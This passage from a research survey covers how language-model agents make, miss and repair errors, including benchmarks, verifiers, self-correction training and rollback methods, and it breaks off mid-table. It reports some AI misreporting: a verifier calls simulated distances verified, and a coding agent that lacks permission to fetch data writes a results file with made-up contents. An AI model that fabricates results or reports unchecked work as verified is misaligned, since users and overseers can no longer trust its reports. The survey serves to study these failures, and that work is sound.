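From their annotations, Rahman and colleagues built Traverse, a benchmark of 1,423 runs and 44,341 steps that tests whether a model can find the first mistake. The best of six frontier models identified the exact step in only 26.8% of failed software repairs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. When answers within three steps of the mistake counted as correct, the best scores rose to about half. Judging only whether a run contained a mistake was easier, but the models made different kinds of errors. On software repairs, GPT-5.5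 caught 82% of the failures, but about two in five of its alarms were false, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the failures.

The researchers then trained Scout, a small verifier with 4 billion parameters, to label every step as correct or incorrect. It first learned from written analyses that agreed with the human labels, and then through reinforcement learning on its own analyses. Most steps in a run are correct, so a verifier could earn a decent score by approving everything. To prevent this, the reward for a failed run depends mainly on a product:

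$$R_{\text{step}} = R_c \times R_i$$

Here $R_c$ is the share of correct steps that Scout leaves alone, and $R_i$ is the share of incorrect steps that it catches. A verifier that approves every step has $R_c = 1$ and $R_i = 0$, so the product is zero, whereas the average would be 0.5.

Scout found first mistakes more accurately than the much larger frontier models. Rahman and colleagues also used it to choose the best of several finished attempts at the same task, which raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench from 81.8% to 90.2%. The gains were smaller on SWE-bench Verified (75.6% to 78.0%) and on the bioinformatics tasks (50.1% to 53.2%). This selection doesn't test whether interrupting a run at its first mistake would have saved it. The labelled step also may not be the one that caused the run to fail. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent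 Failures* that when frontier judges applied the Traverse definition to failed software repairs, the agent's measured chance of success did not drop at 66% of the steps the judges named.

### Contradicting evidence that agents did not use

Wang, Wen and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs looks most directly at whether an agent could have corrected its belief. The runs come from two public collections of work by multi-agent systems, in which several language models divide up a task. Eighty-eight are from Who&When, which contains 184 failed attempts at research questions, each with a human label for the agent responsible and the step that decided the failure. The other seven are from MAD, a collection that accompanies MAST, a taxonomy of 14 ways in which such systems fail.

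Claude read each run in full and filled in a record of 38 fields. It traced each failure back to the earliest fault whose consequences lasted to the end of the run. In the Who&When runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through. Across all 95 runs, 42% of these faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as passing a made-up file path to a tool. Another 11% were observations that an agent misread or dropped.

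The human labels offer a partial check. The step Claude marked as the error's origin was within one step of the human-labelled decisive step in 52 of the 88 Who&When runs. Claude's step was earlier in 37 runs, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the labelled step acted on. It was later in 11 runs.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. Together, these 60 runs make up 88% of the 68. One verifier noted that the distances to a set of gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In 32 of the 68 runs, the evidence was already in the record when the error entered, so the agent had overlooked it while forming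 the belief as well as afterwards.

An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Some response followed in 34 runs, usually a new plan or another attempt. Four of these responses removed part of the wrong state, and none removed all of it.

These percentages come only from failed runs, so they don't show how often agents ignore contradicting evidence in general. They leave out runs in which an agent used the evidence and went on to succeed, and the 92% response rate in the successful terminal runs suggests that such cases are common. Searching for the earliest fault also biases the results toward early origins. A language model did all the annotation, and no person independently checked a sample, so the exact figures are less reliable than the broad pattern.

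In 34 of the 95 runs, a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure. In 16 of the 29 runs by Magentic-One, one of the systems in Who&When, the model provider's content filter blocked a call and the harness then produced the final answer. The early fault may have been real in those runs, but the agents were stopped before they could finish.

### Why a new plan can bring back the old loop

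Magentic-One has a coordinating agent that keeps a progress record and can detect loops. The agent often detected them, but the new plans it then made changed the next action without changing the belief that had caused the loop.

Suppose an agent wrongly believes that a particular website lists a museum's old opening hours. It searches the site repeatedly and finds nothing, until the coordinator reports a loop and asks for a new plan. The agent then tries the site's archive and, when that fails, the site's maps. Each plan is different, and each is reasonable if the hours are somewhere on the site. The agent keeps planning from the same context, which still contains the wrong belief. To break the loop, something has to remove that belief or put it in doubt.

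Restoring an earlier state can fail for the same reason. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state from just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the plan, the task description or the stopping rule was faulty, so the restored agent would have followed it again. In ten of these, a manager gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the question, and restoring one team member to an earlier state would not have given it the correct question. In the remaining four of the 95, the error had spread to shared state that restoring one agent would not fix.

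These judgements come from reading the runs. Nobody restored the agents and ran them again, and random sampling might have led some of them to choose differently. The count of 35 is a reasonable warning against relying on checkpoints alone, but it isn't a measured success rate.

### Evidence for gradual drift

If one early error decides a run, successful and failed attempts at the same task should diverge early. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) tested this with Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. In 515 model-task pairs, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Comparing attempts within a pair holds the model's ability and the task's difficulty constant.

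For each task, Lee defined a canonical set of tools, $C$, as those that appear in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. If $T$ is the set of tools that a run used, its adherence to the canonical path is the overlap divided by the total number of different tools:

$$A = \frac{|T \cap C|}{|T \cup C|}$$

A run that used four of five canonical tools and one other tool would score 4/6, or 0.67. Lee compared the average adherence of successful and failed runs at five points:

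| Share of run completed | Lead of successful runs in adherence |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 |
| 25% | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.012 |
| 75% | 0.015 |
| 100% | 0.039 |

The differences up to the halfway point were not statistically significant. Lee also found that a call to a tool outside the canonical set made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it. Lee concludes from these results that agents drift into failure gradually rather than through a single early mistake.

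That conclusion is too strong for a measure based on tool names. The agent that built a website in the wrong folder could have used the same tools in the right one. The measure also can't show much difference early on, when a run has used few tools and its overlap with the full set is bound to be small. The lead at the halfway point, 0.012, is almost as large as the lead at 75%, which is statistically significant. Lee's data are good evidence that failed runs don't usually start with an unusual choice of tools, but they provide little evidence about what the agent believed when it used them.

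Lee estimates that restarting the least adherent third of runs at the 75% point would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. The estimate assumes that restarted runs would match the adherence of successful ones. Lee did not restart any runs.

Gradual decline and a persistent false belief can also occur in the same run. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues treat false assumptions and accumulated errors as separate categories and allow one run to have both. Across more than 3,100 runs, planning and memory failures became dominant as tasks grew longer. The memory failures include losing track of an instruction the agent had understood earlier, which differs from holding a wrong belief from the start.

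### Experiments that choose the starting belief

Researchers who read finished runs can only infer that an early belief caused the failure. They can test this more strongly by choosing the agent's early belief and observing the result. In *DeepRewind*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) ranked five competing hypotheses for each research task by plausibility, then started a GPT-4o agent on either the most or the least plausible one.

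| Outcome | Best hypothesis | Worst hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Expected findings recovered (DRBench tasks) | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Accepted claims that later evidence invalidated | 24.0% | 46.4% |

Only the starting hypothesis differed, so this is causal evidence that a bad start does lasting harm. With a wrong hypothesis, the agent still recovered about three-quarters as many findings as it did from the best start. GPT-4o is also an old model by now.

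An agent can also keep a wrong belief because it never gathers the evidence that would challenge it. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent chose between a better and a worse peer to do a job in each of 50 rounds. In most runs, the agent settled on one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, often the worse one. The neglected peer produced no new results, so the agent had little evidence that could change its mind. Telling such an agent to reread its history would not help much, because it needs to try the other peer. In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), which tested agents on simple equations with several variables, agents did gather new evidence but tended to interpret it as support for their first hypothesis.

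Finding contrary evidence does not always lead an agent to correct a wrong belief. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) examined search agents whose users had supplied a hypothesis, which was sometimes wrong. Accuracy sometimes fell even though agents opened more of the documents that contradicted a wrong answer, and sometimes rose with little change in what they opened. The order of the evidence affected answers more when agents searched for documents themselves than when they received all the evidence in full at the start. This suggests that the models could weigh the evidence reasonably well and that part of the harm came from the search.

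An agent that settles on a view early may be right. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B answer 100 research questions ten times each and compared the model's internal activations at the fourth step. When the activations were more similar across the ten runs, the runs varied less in length, although much of that link came from the runs having retrieved the same documents. Similarity didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, averaging 0.90 for questions the model usually got right and 0.93 for those on which it kept giving the same wrong answer. On 23 of the questions, all ten runs were wrong. If a model makes the same mistake every time, having it try again is unlikely to help.

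An agent can also act badly when its beliefs are correct. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) compared models' preferred actions with their reports about the current state of the environment. In 161 cases, a model's preference changed from the best action to a worse one. In 66 of these (41%), all six of the model's reports about the environment were correct, so correcting those beliefs could not have helped. *Beyond Memory* (2026), which describes agents as caught in "belief trapping", likewise found that making an agent's beliefs explicit was not enough by itself, and added checks that test the beliefs and repair them during the run.

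### How to separate the two accounts

Both accounts predict that mistakes will cluster and that a run will get worse after an early error. They differ on what should happen if an experimenter edits one part of the history. Consider an agent that has misdiagnosed a software bug and has also made several unrelated slips, such as mistyped commands. An experimenter could freeze the run and let the agent continue from different versions of the record:

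| Version of the history | Prediction if errors breed errors | Prediction if a wrong belief persists |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis corrected, slips left in | New slips stay frequent | Most of the lost success returns |
| Diagnosis left wrong, slips removed | New slips become rarer | The run still fails |

The experiment would also need an untouched version and one with both corrections for comparison. It would have to count new errors separately from actions that follow correctly from a wrong diagnosis, or one persistent belief would look like a rising error rate. The files would have to match each edited history, because a record that omits an error still present in the environment causes separate harm.

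The grid-filling experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues covers part of the first row. Their truthful note corrected one value and left the rest of the history unchanged. It added 15.2 percentage points over a neutral note, 11.6 from directly repairing the square it named and 3.6 from improvement in the other squares. Correcting a wrong diagnosis could matter much more in a debugging task, where every later step may depend on it.

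A note that gave only the correct value kept most of the gain. The result was inconclusive when the note identified the error but didn't give the correct value. An overseer often knows that something is wrong without knowing the right answer, and this experiment doesn't show that a warning alone would help.

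## The case for letting the agent correct itself

If an overseer suspects a mistake but doesn't know how to fix it, the simplest response is to let the agent carry on. Many errors are brief, as when an agent clicks on the wrong field, sees that nothing has happened and clicks on the right one. An overseer who steps in at every slip will often be too late to help. Stepping in can also do harm, because a reset discards good work and an outside correction may be wrong. An agent that has repaired one error is also more likely to repair the next one of the same type. Newer models are better at repair. On a shared set of desktop tasks, *When to Intervene?* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4%.

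A few years ago the case for waiting was much weaker, because language models were poor at finding their own mistakes.

### Reflection by prompting

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model draft, criticise and revise its own work for up to four rounds, without any training. Each request included the earlier drafts and criticisms. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, and GPT-4's score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6.

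On maths problems, the same model's score rose only from 92.9 to 93.1. ChatGPT's feedback on its own maths answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than five points. The models rarely spotted their own errors, though they could often fix one once they knew about it.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied reflection to agents. After a failed attempt, a model writes a short lesson about what went wrong, the environment resets, and the agent tries again with its last few lessons in the context. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, a simple rule marked an attempt as failed if the agent repeated an action with the same result more than three times or took more than 30 actions. Over a series of trials, the agent solved 130 of 134 tasks. A version that restarted without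 lessons stopped improving after six or seven trials.

Reflexion, often cited as evidence that agents can correct themselves, actually restarts the task and gives the agent a note from the failed attempt. Within a single attempt, the agents often failed to recover. In one common failure, an agent took several actions as if it were holding an object it didn't have, then could not trace its way back to the mistake.

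Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that some of the reported gains came from outside help. Several earlier experiments, including Reflexion's question-answering tests, had used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising. A model that tries again only when it is wrong can never spoil a right answer. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without this signal:

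| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping when correct | Revised without outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Without the signal, accuracy fell in every row. Huang and colleagues also questioned one of Self-Refine's successes, a task in which the model writes text that includes a long list of given concepts. The task instructions were clearer in the request for feedback than in the original prompt. With a clearer original prompt, the first draft covered 81.8% of the concepts, and running Self-Refine on that draft lowered coverage to 75.1%.

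These models are old, and they had nothing to check their answers against. An agent usually has something to check against, like a failed test, a tool error or a page that doesn't load. The result applies more directly to mistakes that produce no visible sign, such as a false assumption about what the user wants.

### Training a model to correct itself

The obvious way to teach a model to correct itself is to fine-tune it on examples of it fixing its own answers. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition maths problems. Before training, asking for a second attempt lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. The best fine-tuned version improved by 1.8 percentage points on its second attempt.

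The gain was small partly because the examples contain the old model's mistakes, and the trained model makes different ones. During training, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its own. DAgger addresses the same problem in imitation learning. Also, a model can do equally well on the training problems by giving its best answer first and then changing little or nothing, which Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse.

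Reinforcement learning deals with the first problem, because the model practises on its own current mistakes. Ordinary reinforcement learning still led to behaviour collapse, so Kumar and colleagues split the training into two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt, $y_2$, and penalises the model if its first attempts drift away from those of the original model:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(y_2, y^*) - \beta_2 \, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_1) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_1)\big) \right]$$

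Here $r$ is 1 if the answer matches the correct one, $y^*$, and 0 if not. $D_{KL}$ measures how far the model's distribution of first answers to the problem $x_1$ has moved from the original, and $\beta_2$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the first attempts can't improve much, the model can earn more reward only by getting better at correcting them.

The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second one for progress:

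$$b = \alpha \,\big( r(y_2, y^*) - r(y_1, y^*) \big)$$

If $\alpha$ is 2, for example, the second attempt earns 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right answer, 0 for staying wrong, and −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

After this training, the model's accuracy on the maths problems rose from 60.0% at the first attempt to 64.4% at the second. That change between attempts was 15.6 points better than the original model's, nearly all because the trained model spoiled fewer right answers. It did so on 1.4% of problems, down from 15.8%, while the share of wrong answers it fixed rose only from 4.6% to 5.8% of problems. In programming, the gain came mostly from fixing more wrong answers. The trained model fixed 15.2% of the problems at the second attempt, up from 7.9%, and its accuracy rose from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts.

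The training covered a single round of correction, after the model was told there might be an error. An agent in the middle of a run has to decide for itself when to look for errors.

### Training agents to recover

Agents that operate a phone or computer through its graphical interface see a new screen after every action, which gives them a better chance of noticing mistakes. Their usual training doesn't teach them to notice mistakes, because almost all the demonstrations are of successful runs. *GUI-Reflection* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that such training can even make them worse at it. Given the screens before and after an action, the base model identified 51% of the actions that had failed to achieve their purpose, but 22% after standard pre-training on screen interfaces. Adding exercises in checking actions, undoing them and trying again raised the figure to 94%.

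Wu and colleagues altered successful runs to create examples of an agent correcting its mistakes. Sometimes they changed the stated goal so that a correct action became a plausible mistake, then wrote a next step in which the agent noticed and corrected it. Other times they inserted an action that did nothing, such as scrolling down at the bottom of a page. Later the agent practised on live Android tasks, and software wrote corrections for its mistakes.

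On the harder tasks in that environment, the agent's success rate was 14.6% without any of this repair data, 23.6% with the altered demonstrations, and 34.7% when it also learned from corrections to its own mistakes. The gain was smaller on AndroidWorld, an outside benchmark, where the agent scored 34.5%, compared with 33.0% for an existing model of similar size.

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, measured how well agents recover in runs that have already gone wrong. Each of their 1,216 test cases replays a run up to a known mistake, or up to five steps past it, and then lets another agent take over with that history. Delay made recovery harder, with Qwen3-VL-Plus completing 46.1% of tasks when it took over one step after the mistake and 33.5% five steps after. Recovery also took more than recognising the error. GPT-5.1 recognised about 34% of errors both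 alone and when a separate model located the screen elements for it, but when it took over five steps after the mistake, it completed 11.2% of tasks alone and 29.1% with that help.

Bu and colleagues also trained agents on recoveries. Their system returns a failed run to the point of the error, gives a model advice drawn from other attempts at the same task, and lets the model continue. It also branches off from fragile points in successful runs to find new mistakes. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting data completed 47.4% of the desktop tasks in the standard OSWorld benchmark and succeeded in all four attempts on 33.8%.

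In a smaller experiment, adding reflections on agents' mistakes to the training data raised success from 15.3% to 18.8%, while reflections on human mistakes raised it only to 16.1%. Success was highest, at 21.4%, when a tenth of the training steps involved reflection. At three-tenths it fell to 14.8%, lower than with no reflection data. Too much second-guessing wastes an agent's steps, much as it led GPT-3.5 to change right answers to wrong ones.

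A large share of the problems that tool-calling agents face come from external services that time out or return errors. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 24,510 real error messages and injected similar failures into 557 simulated environments. They compared successful and failed runs of the same task and used the differences to write recovery rules for each environment. They then had Qwen3-8B continue or restart failed runs with the relevant rule in its context. The successful attempts became training examples, with the rule deleted so that the model would learn to act without it. Finally, they trained the model with reinforcement learning while some of the tools still failed.

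| Agent | Score without faults | Score with faulty tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.2 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 62.1 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.0 | 61.0 |

Training greatly improved the model's performance both with faulty tools and with working ones. Faults lowered its score by 38%, compared with 46% before training, so most of the improvement is general skill rather than resilience. When Dong and colleagues had the model continue from a mistake, they also restored the environment to its state before the mistake, which gives an agent little practice at undoing damage it has already done.

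### How often agents repair their own errors

Those experiments create the error or choose the starting point, whereas *When to Intervene?* counts the errors that arose and the repairs that agents made in ordinary runs. Its dataset, ReInBench, has 1,259 runs containing 1,403 errors. Two language models labelled the errors independently, and three researchers then checked every label. An error counts as repaired once the record shows that the obstacle is gone, whether or not the agent finishes the task.

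In one run, an agent searching for flights selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, typed "SEA" there, noticed the problem one step later, and was back on the airline's site three steps after that. But in 172 of the 725 repairs, the problem went away as the agent kept working, and the agent never showed that it had noticed.

| | Desktop tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 986 | 273 |
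| Errors | 1,202 | 201 |
| Errors repaired | 659 (54.8%) | 66 (32.8%) |
| Median steps to repair | 2 | 3 |
| Longest repair, in steps | 78 | 48 |

The gap between desktop and web tasks may be due to the agents rather than the tasks. All the web runs used GPT-5 in one harness, while the desktop runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5.

An overseer who waits two or three steps before interrupting will avoid many needless interruptions, but the case for waiting gets weaker after that. On desktop tasks, agents made at least half of their repairs within two steps, which fixed at least 27% of all errors. They later repaired at most 38% of the errors that remained. On web tasks, they repaired at most 20% of the errors that remained after three steps. These estimates assume that the repairs with known timings are typical.

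Differences between models support the claim that repair is improving. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left about 1.05 errors unrepaired per run, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 left about 0.35, because the newer model made fewer errors and repaired a larger share of them. Current models may do better still.

Repairing some errors was not enough to rescue a run:

| Errors repaired in the run | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
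| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

A single remaining error can block a task, which would explain why partial repair looks no better than none. But the comparison is probably biased against partial repair, because a run needs at least two errors to be partly repaired, while the other groups include runs with just one. The partly repaired runs therefore probably involve harder tasks. Some errors are harmless, since about a fifth of the runs with no repairs still succeeded.

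### Predicting which errors will last

An overseer could leave an error alone if it could tell that the agent would repair it. *When to Intervene?* proposes a predictor, ReCoF, for this purpose. ReCoF takes the task and up to five recent steps, ending with the error, and predicts whether the agent will fail to repair it.

ReCoF combines two kinds of evidence. A set of small classifiers, trained on past errors and their outcomes, looks for patterns in the text and screenshots. A language model also reads the case and gives a yes-or-no verdict. A final formula adds up the classifiers' scores, and the verdict changes how much each score counts:

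$$w_j(a) = w_j^{(p)} + (2a - 1)\, w_j^{(r)}$$

The verdict $a$ is 1 if the language model predicts that the error will last and 0 if it predicts a repair. The weight on classifier $j$ is $w_j^{(p)} + w_j^{(r)}$ when $a = 1$ and $w_j^{(p)} - w_j^{(r)}$ when $a = 0$. The training data determine both $w_j^{(p)}$ and $w_j^{(r)}$.

The main measure is macro-F1, which averages the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) over lasting and repaired errors:

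| Model being watched | Macro-F1, best alternative | Macro-F1, ReCoF | Lasting errors caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8 | 73.5 | 74.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9 | 74.2 | 64.4% | 72.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61.7 | 73.0 | 58.9% | 71.1% |

Roughly three in ten of ReCoF's alarms were false, and it missed between a quarter and two-fifths of the lasting errors. The test set had only 238 errors. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, ReCoF led the best alternative by 1.3 points, less than the typical variation between ReCoF's training runs.

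The researchers also told the predictor which step contained the error. A real overseer wouldn't have that information, and finding the step is a separate problem for failure monitors. The researchers didn't carry out any interventions, so ReCoF's scores don't show whether acting on its alarms would complete more tasks. An error that the agent won't repair may be impossible for anyone else to repair, and an error that the agent would repair after 40 steps may still be worth correcting at once.

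### How the error message reaches the agent

Repair also depends on how the harness presents a failure. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested this on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary fault, change the value if the error identifies a bad one, and stop and tell the user if the service refuses access.

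When the error stayed in the tool's own message, as it normally does, five of the first six models retried after at most 37% of temporary faults. Moving the same error into a separate note made those five act correctly almost every time. Gumaan's much smaller models, by contrast, repeated failed calls too readily, so advice about retries may not carry over from one model to another.

The first version of the note replaced the failed call, and Llama-3.1-8B unexpectedly kept calling tools after errors that no retry could fix. Telling it "Do not call any tool again" did not help in any of 60 cases. Keeping the failed call and adding a new user message after it made the model stop in 59 of 60. Llama-3.3-70B showed the same pattern, stopping in 95% of cases with the original message, 2% with the failed call removed, and 100% with the call kept and a new message added. For the other models, keeping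 the call made almost no difference on average.

Woo and colleagues then built the second version into the software that serves the model. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately faulty tools, it raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It produced no measurable gain on a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet, which scores the final state after a series of requests. One better step may not change that state.

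In a small test, a coding agent lacked permission to fetch some data. With the note, it reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without the note, one of the two models tested reported the problem in 67% of runs and produced a results file with made-up contents in 33%, while the other did each in 50% of runs.

The notes included a sentence on what to do next, so these results show how well models follow advice about an error, not how well they diagnose one. The software also has to recognise the type of error, and on ToolMaze it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of explicit errors. If a payment times out after going through, wrong advice to retry may lead the agent to charge the customer twice. Woo and colleagues therefore recommend advising a retry only for calls that are safe to repeat.

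### Why other studies found almost no repair

ReInBench's repair rate of 54.8% is compatible with the finding by Wang, Wen and colleagues that no response fully removed the original error in the 95 failed runs they examined, because the two studies counted different errors. ReInBench includes every local error, in both successful and failed runs. Wang, Wen and colleagues looked only for the lasting fault behind each failure, which excluded any fault the agent had fully repaired.

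Suppose agents make 1,000 errors and repair 550 of them, and 300 of the remaining 450 cause a run to fail. A researcher who counts every error will correctly report a repair rate of 55%, while one who starts from the failures and looks for their causes will, just as correctly, find 300 errors and no repairs.

ReInBench supports this explanation. Even in its unsuccessful runs, agents repaired an average of 37.8% of their errors. A study that follows only the error that caused each failure misses those repairs.

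The types of error probably differ as well. Many of the errors in ReInBench are slips such as typing in the wrong field, and the next screen often reveals them. Most of the original faults in the 95 failed runs were wrong decisions or fabrications. In the tests by Bu and colleagues, agents had much more trouble recovering from planning errors and misjudgements of a task's progress than from slips in carrying out an action. An overseer can therefore wait a few steps after a failed click or a clear error message, but has less reason to wait when the plan looks wrong.

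## The case for returning to an earlier state

An agent that continues after making a wrong plan has to work with the results of its mistake. A rollback removes everything from the mistake onwards and keeps the earlier work. If the rollback restores both the environment and the context, it recovers any files the agent damaged and removes the wrong steps from the context, where they could prompt further errors or support a false belief.

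The best direct evidence comes from AgentRewind, a system Zhuang and colleagues built to save context and files together at every decision. They took 50 engineering runs that had stopped after failing the same check five times in a row, and made two identical copies of each run's files and context. In one copy the agent could only continue, and in the other it could also return to an earlier point. Both agents received the record of the failure and a request to try something different. The agents that could only continue finished 4 of the 50 tasks, while those that could go back finished 15. Differences in difficulty can't explain the gap, because each pair had the same task and history. But all 50 runs were already stuck, and the gain may be smaller for a run that is still making progress.

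### Backtracking in tree search

Rollback for agents comes from tree search, in which a program extends a partial solution in several ways, scores the results and returns to a better branch when the current one looks poor. Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method, brought this to language models. As *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the model proposes partial solutions and usually scores them, and a fixed procedure such as breadth-first search selects which one to extend. One of the problems used to test Tree of Thoughts is the Game of 24, where the model must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The whole state is a few lines of text, so going back only requires sending the earlier lines to the model again.

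*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) extended the idea to agents with a method called LATS. It samples several possible actions at each step and explores them with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries promising branches more often while still sampling the others. Two actions are comparable only if both start from the same state. If the first deletes a file, the harness has to restore the file before it tries the second. Search over actions therefore requires the harness to either restore a saved snapshot of the environment or reset the environment and repeat the earlier actions to reach the same state.

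TreeFlex replaces the fixed procedure with the agent's own judgement. The harness saves the state after each stretch of work, along with a short summary. The model reads all the summaries, picks a saved state and writes an instruction for what to do there. The harness then restores that state and the context that led to it. On SWE-bench Verified, a 9-billion-parameter model using TreeFlex resolved 51.1% of the software problems before reinforcement learning and 54.9% afterwards. During that training, the share of runs that returned to an earlier state fell from 43.0% to 12.2%. Perhaps the model learned to avoid bad branches, which takes less work than escaping them. Runs still took 29.3 minutes on average, compared with 6.4 for a rival system that resolved 43.3%.

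### Checking each step

Most agent methods follow a single course of action and go back only when something looks wrong. *Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes GA-Rollback, in which one model acts and a second, the assistant, reviews the run after each action. If the assistant finds mistakes, it identifies the earliest one and explains it. The harness then resets the environment, repeats the actions that came before the mistake, adds the explanation to the first model's context, and asks that model for a new action.

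The assistant can be wrong, so the harness filters its feedback. For feedback $Y$ made up of $m$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, it computes the average probability that the assistant gave to each token, where $X$ is the task and the run so far:

$$\text{Score}_Y = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, X)$$

The harness ignores feedback that scores below 0.93. On household tasks, the assistant also has to wait until the agent has taken six actions, because early exploration can look like a series of mistakes.

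With Qwen2.5-14B in both roles, GA-Rollback raised success on the WebShop shopping tasks from 34.0% to 41.2%. Without the filter, it reached only 37.2%. The filter's score measures how predictable the assistant's wording was, so a confident misdiagnosis can still pass it. The method also used about 34,100 tokens per shopping task instead of 5,400, and took 116 seconds instead of 22. On the Game of 24, it solved 18.4% of problems, compared with 6.4% for Tree of Thoughts, but used twice as many tokens.

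*Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents WebRollback, in which a critique module evaluates the new page after every action and decides whether to continue or go back. If the decision is to go back, a second module reads the list of earlier states and picks one, which may be several steps back. The browser then loads the web address stored for that state, and the harness drops the later steps from the record.

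Zhang and colleagues compared WebRollback with best-first search, which always moves to the state with the highest score. A page on the way to the goal may not look promising yet, so best-first search often leaves it too soon. On WebVoyager with Llama 3.3 70B, a plain agent completed 38.1% of tasks, best-first search 39.8% and WebRollback 44.3%. WebRollback changed state 3.2 times per task and best-first search 5.3 times. With Qwen2.5-72B, WebRollback's lead over the plain agent was only 2.3 points, less than the variation between runs.

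*BacktrackAgent* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone agent that never goes back more than one step. The agent executes a proposed action and inspects the result. A simple rule rejects the action if it is invalid or leaves the page unchanged, and a trained model judges whether it helps with the task. If the action fails either check, another model proposes a replacement using the pages from before and after the action.

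These checks raised task success from 48.5% to 54.1% on Mobile3M, a collection of phone tasks, and roughly halved the agent's speed. In the published breakdown, about 195 of every 1,000 proposed actions were wrong. The checks flagged 85 of these, and the agent found the right replacement for 24. The checks also flagged 28 correct actions, and the agent changed 8 of those to wrong ones. The small net gain of 16 correct actions per 1,000 still raised task success because a task needs several correct actions in a row.

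Mobile3M contains a map of where each action leads, so the agent could see the real result of an action and then undo it without lasting effects. When Wu and colleagues replaced the resulting page with the previous page and a mark showing where the agent had tapped, nearly all of the gain in task success disappeared. The method depends on seeing real results, and on a real phone some of them, such as a completed purchase, would be permanent.

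### Restoring context and files together

In AgentRewind, the agent itself decides when to go back. It can ask for a list of up to 80 checkpoints, each with a summary of what happened next. It picks one and writes a note for its restored self, covering ideas it has ruled out and alternatives to try. The harness restores the files and context to that checkpoint and adds the notes from all earlier attempts. Instead of rerunning the steps before the checkpoint, it takes their model outputs and tool results from a log.

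Zhuang and colleagues tested this on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering assignments they adapted from existing benchmarks. Each assignment has 5 to 12 ordered requirements. When the agent submits its work, an automatic checker describes the first requirement the work does not meet. A run ends in failure after five consecutive submissions fail at the same requirement.

| Strategy after a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
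|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

AgentRewind's lead over the best alternative was small on tasks where the continuing agent's runs were short, and much larger on the others. With GPT-5.4 mini, AgentRewind succeeded more often than restarting, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 completed 78.7% of tasks by continuing, 70.8% by restarting with notes and 83.1% with AgentRewind.

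The researchers then removed one part of the system at a time, using GPT-5.4 on MettleBench:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
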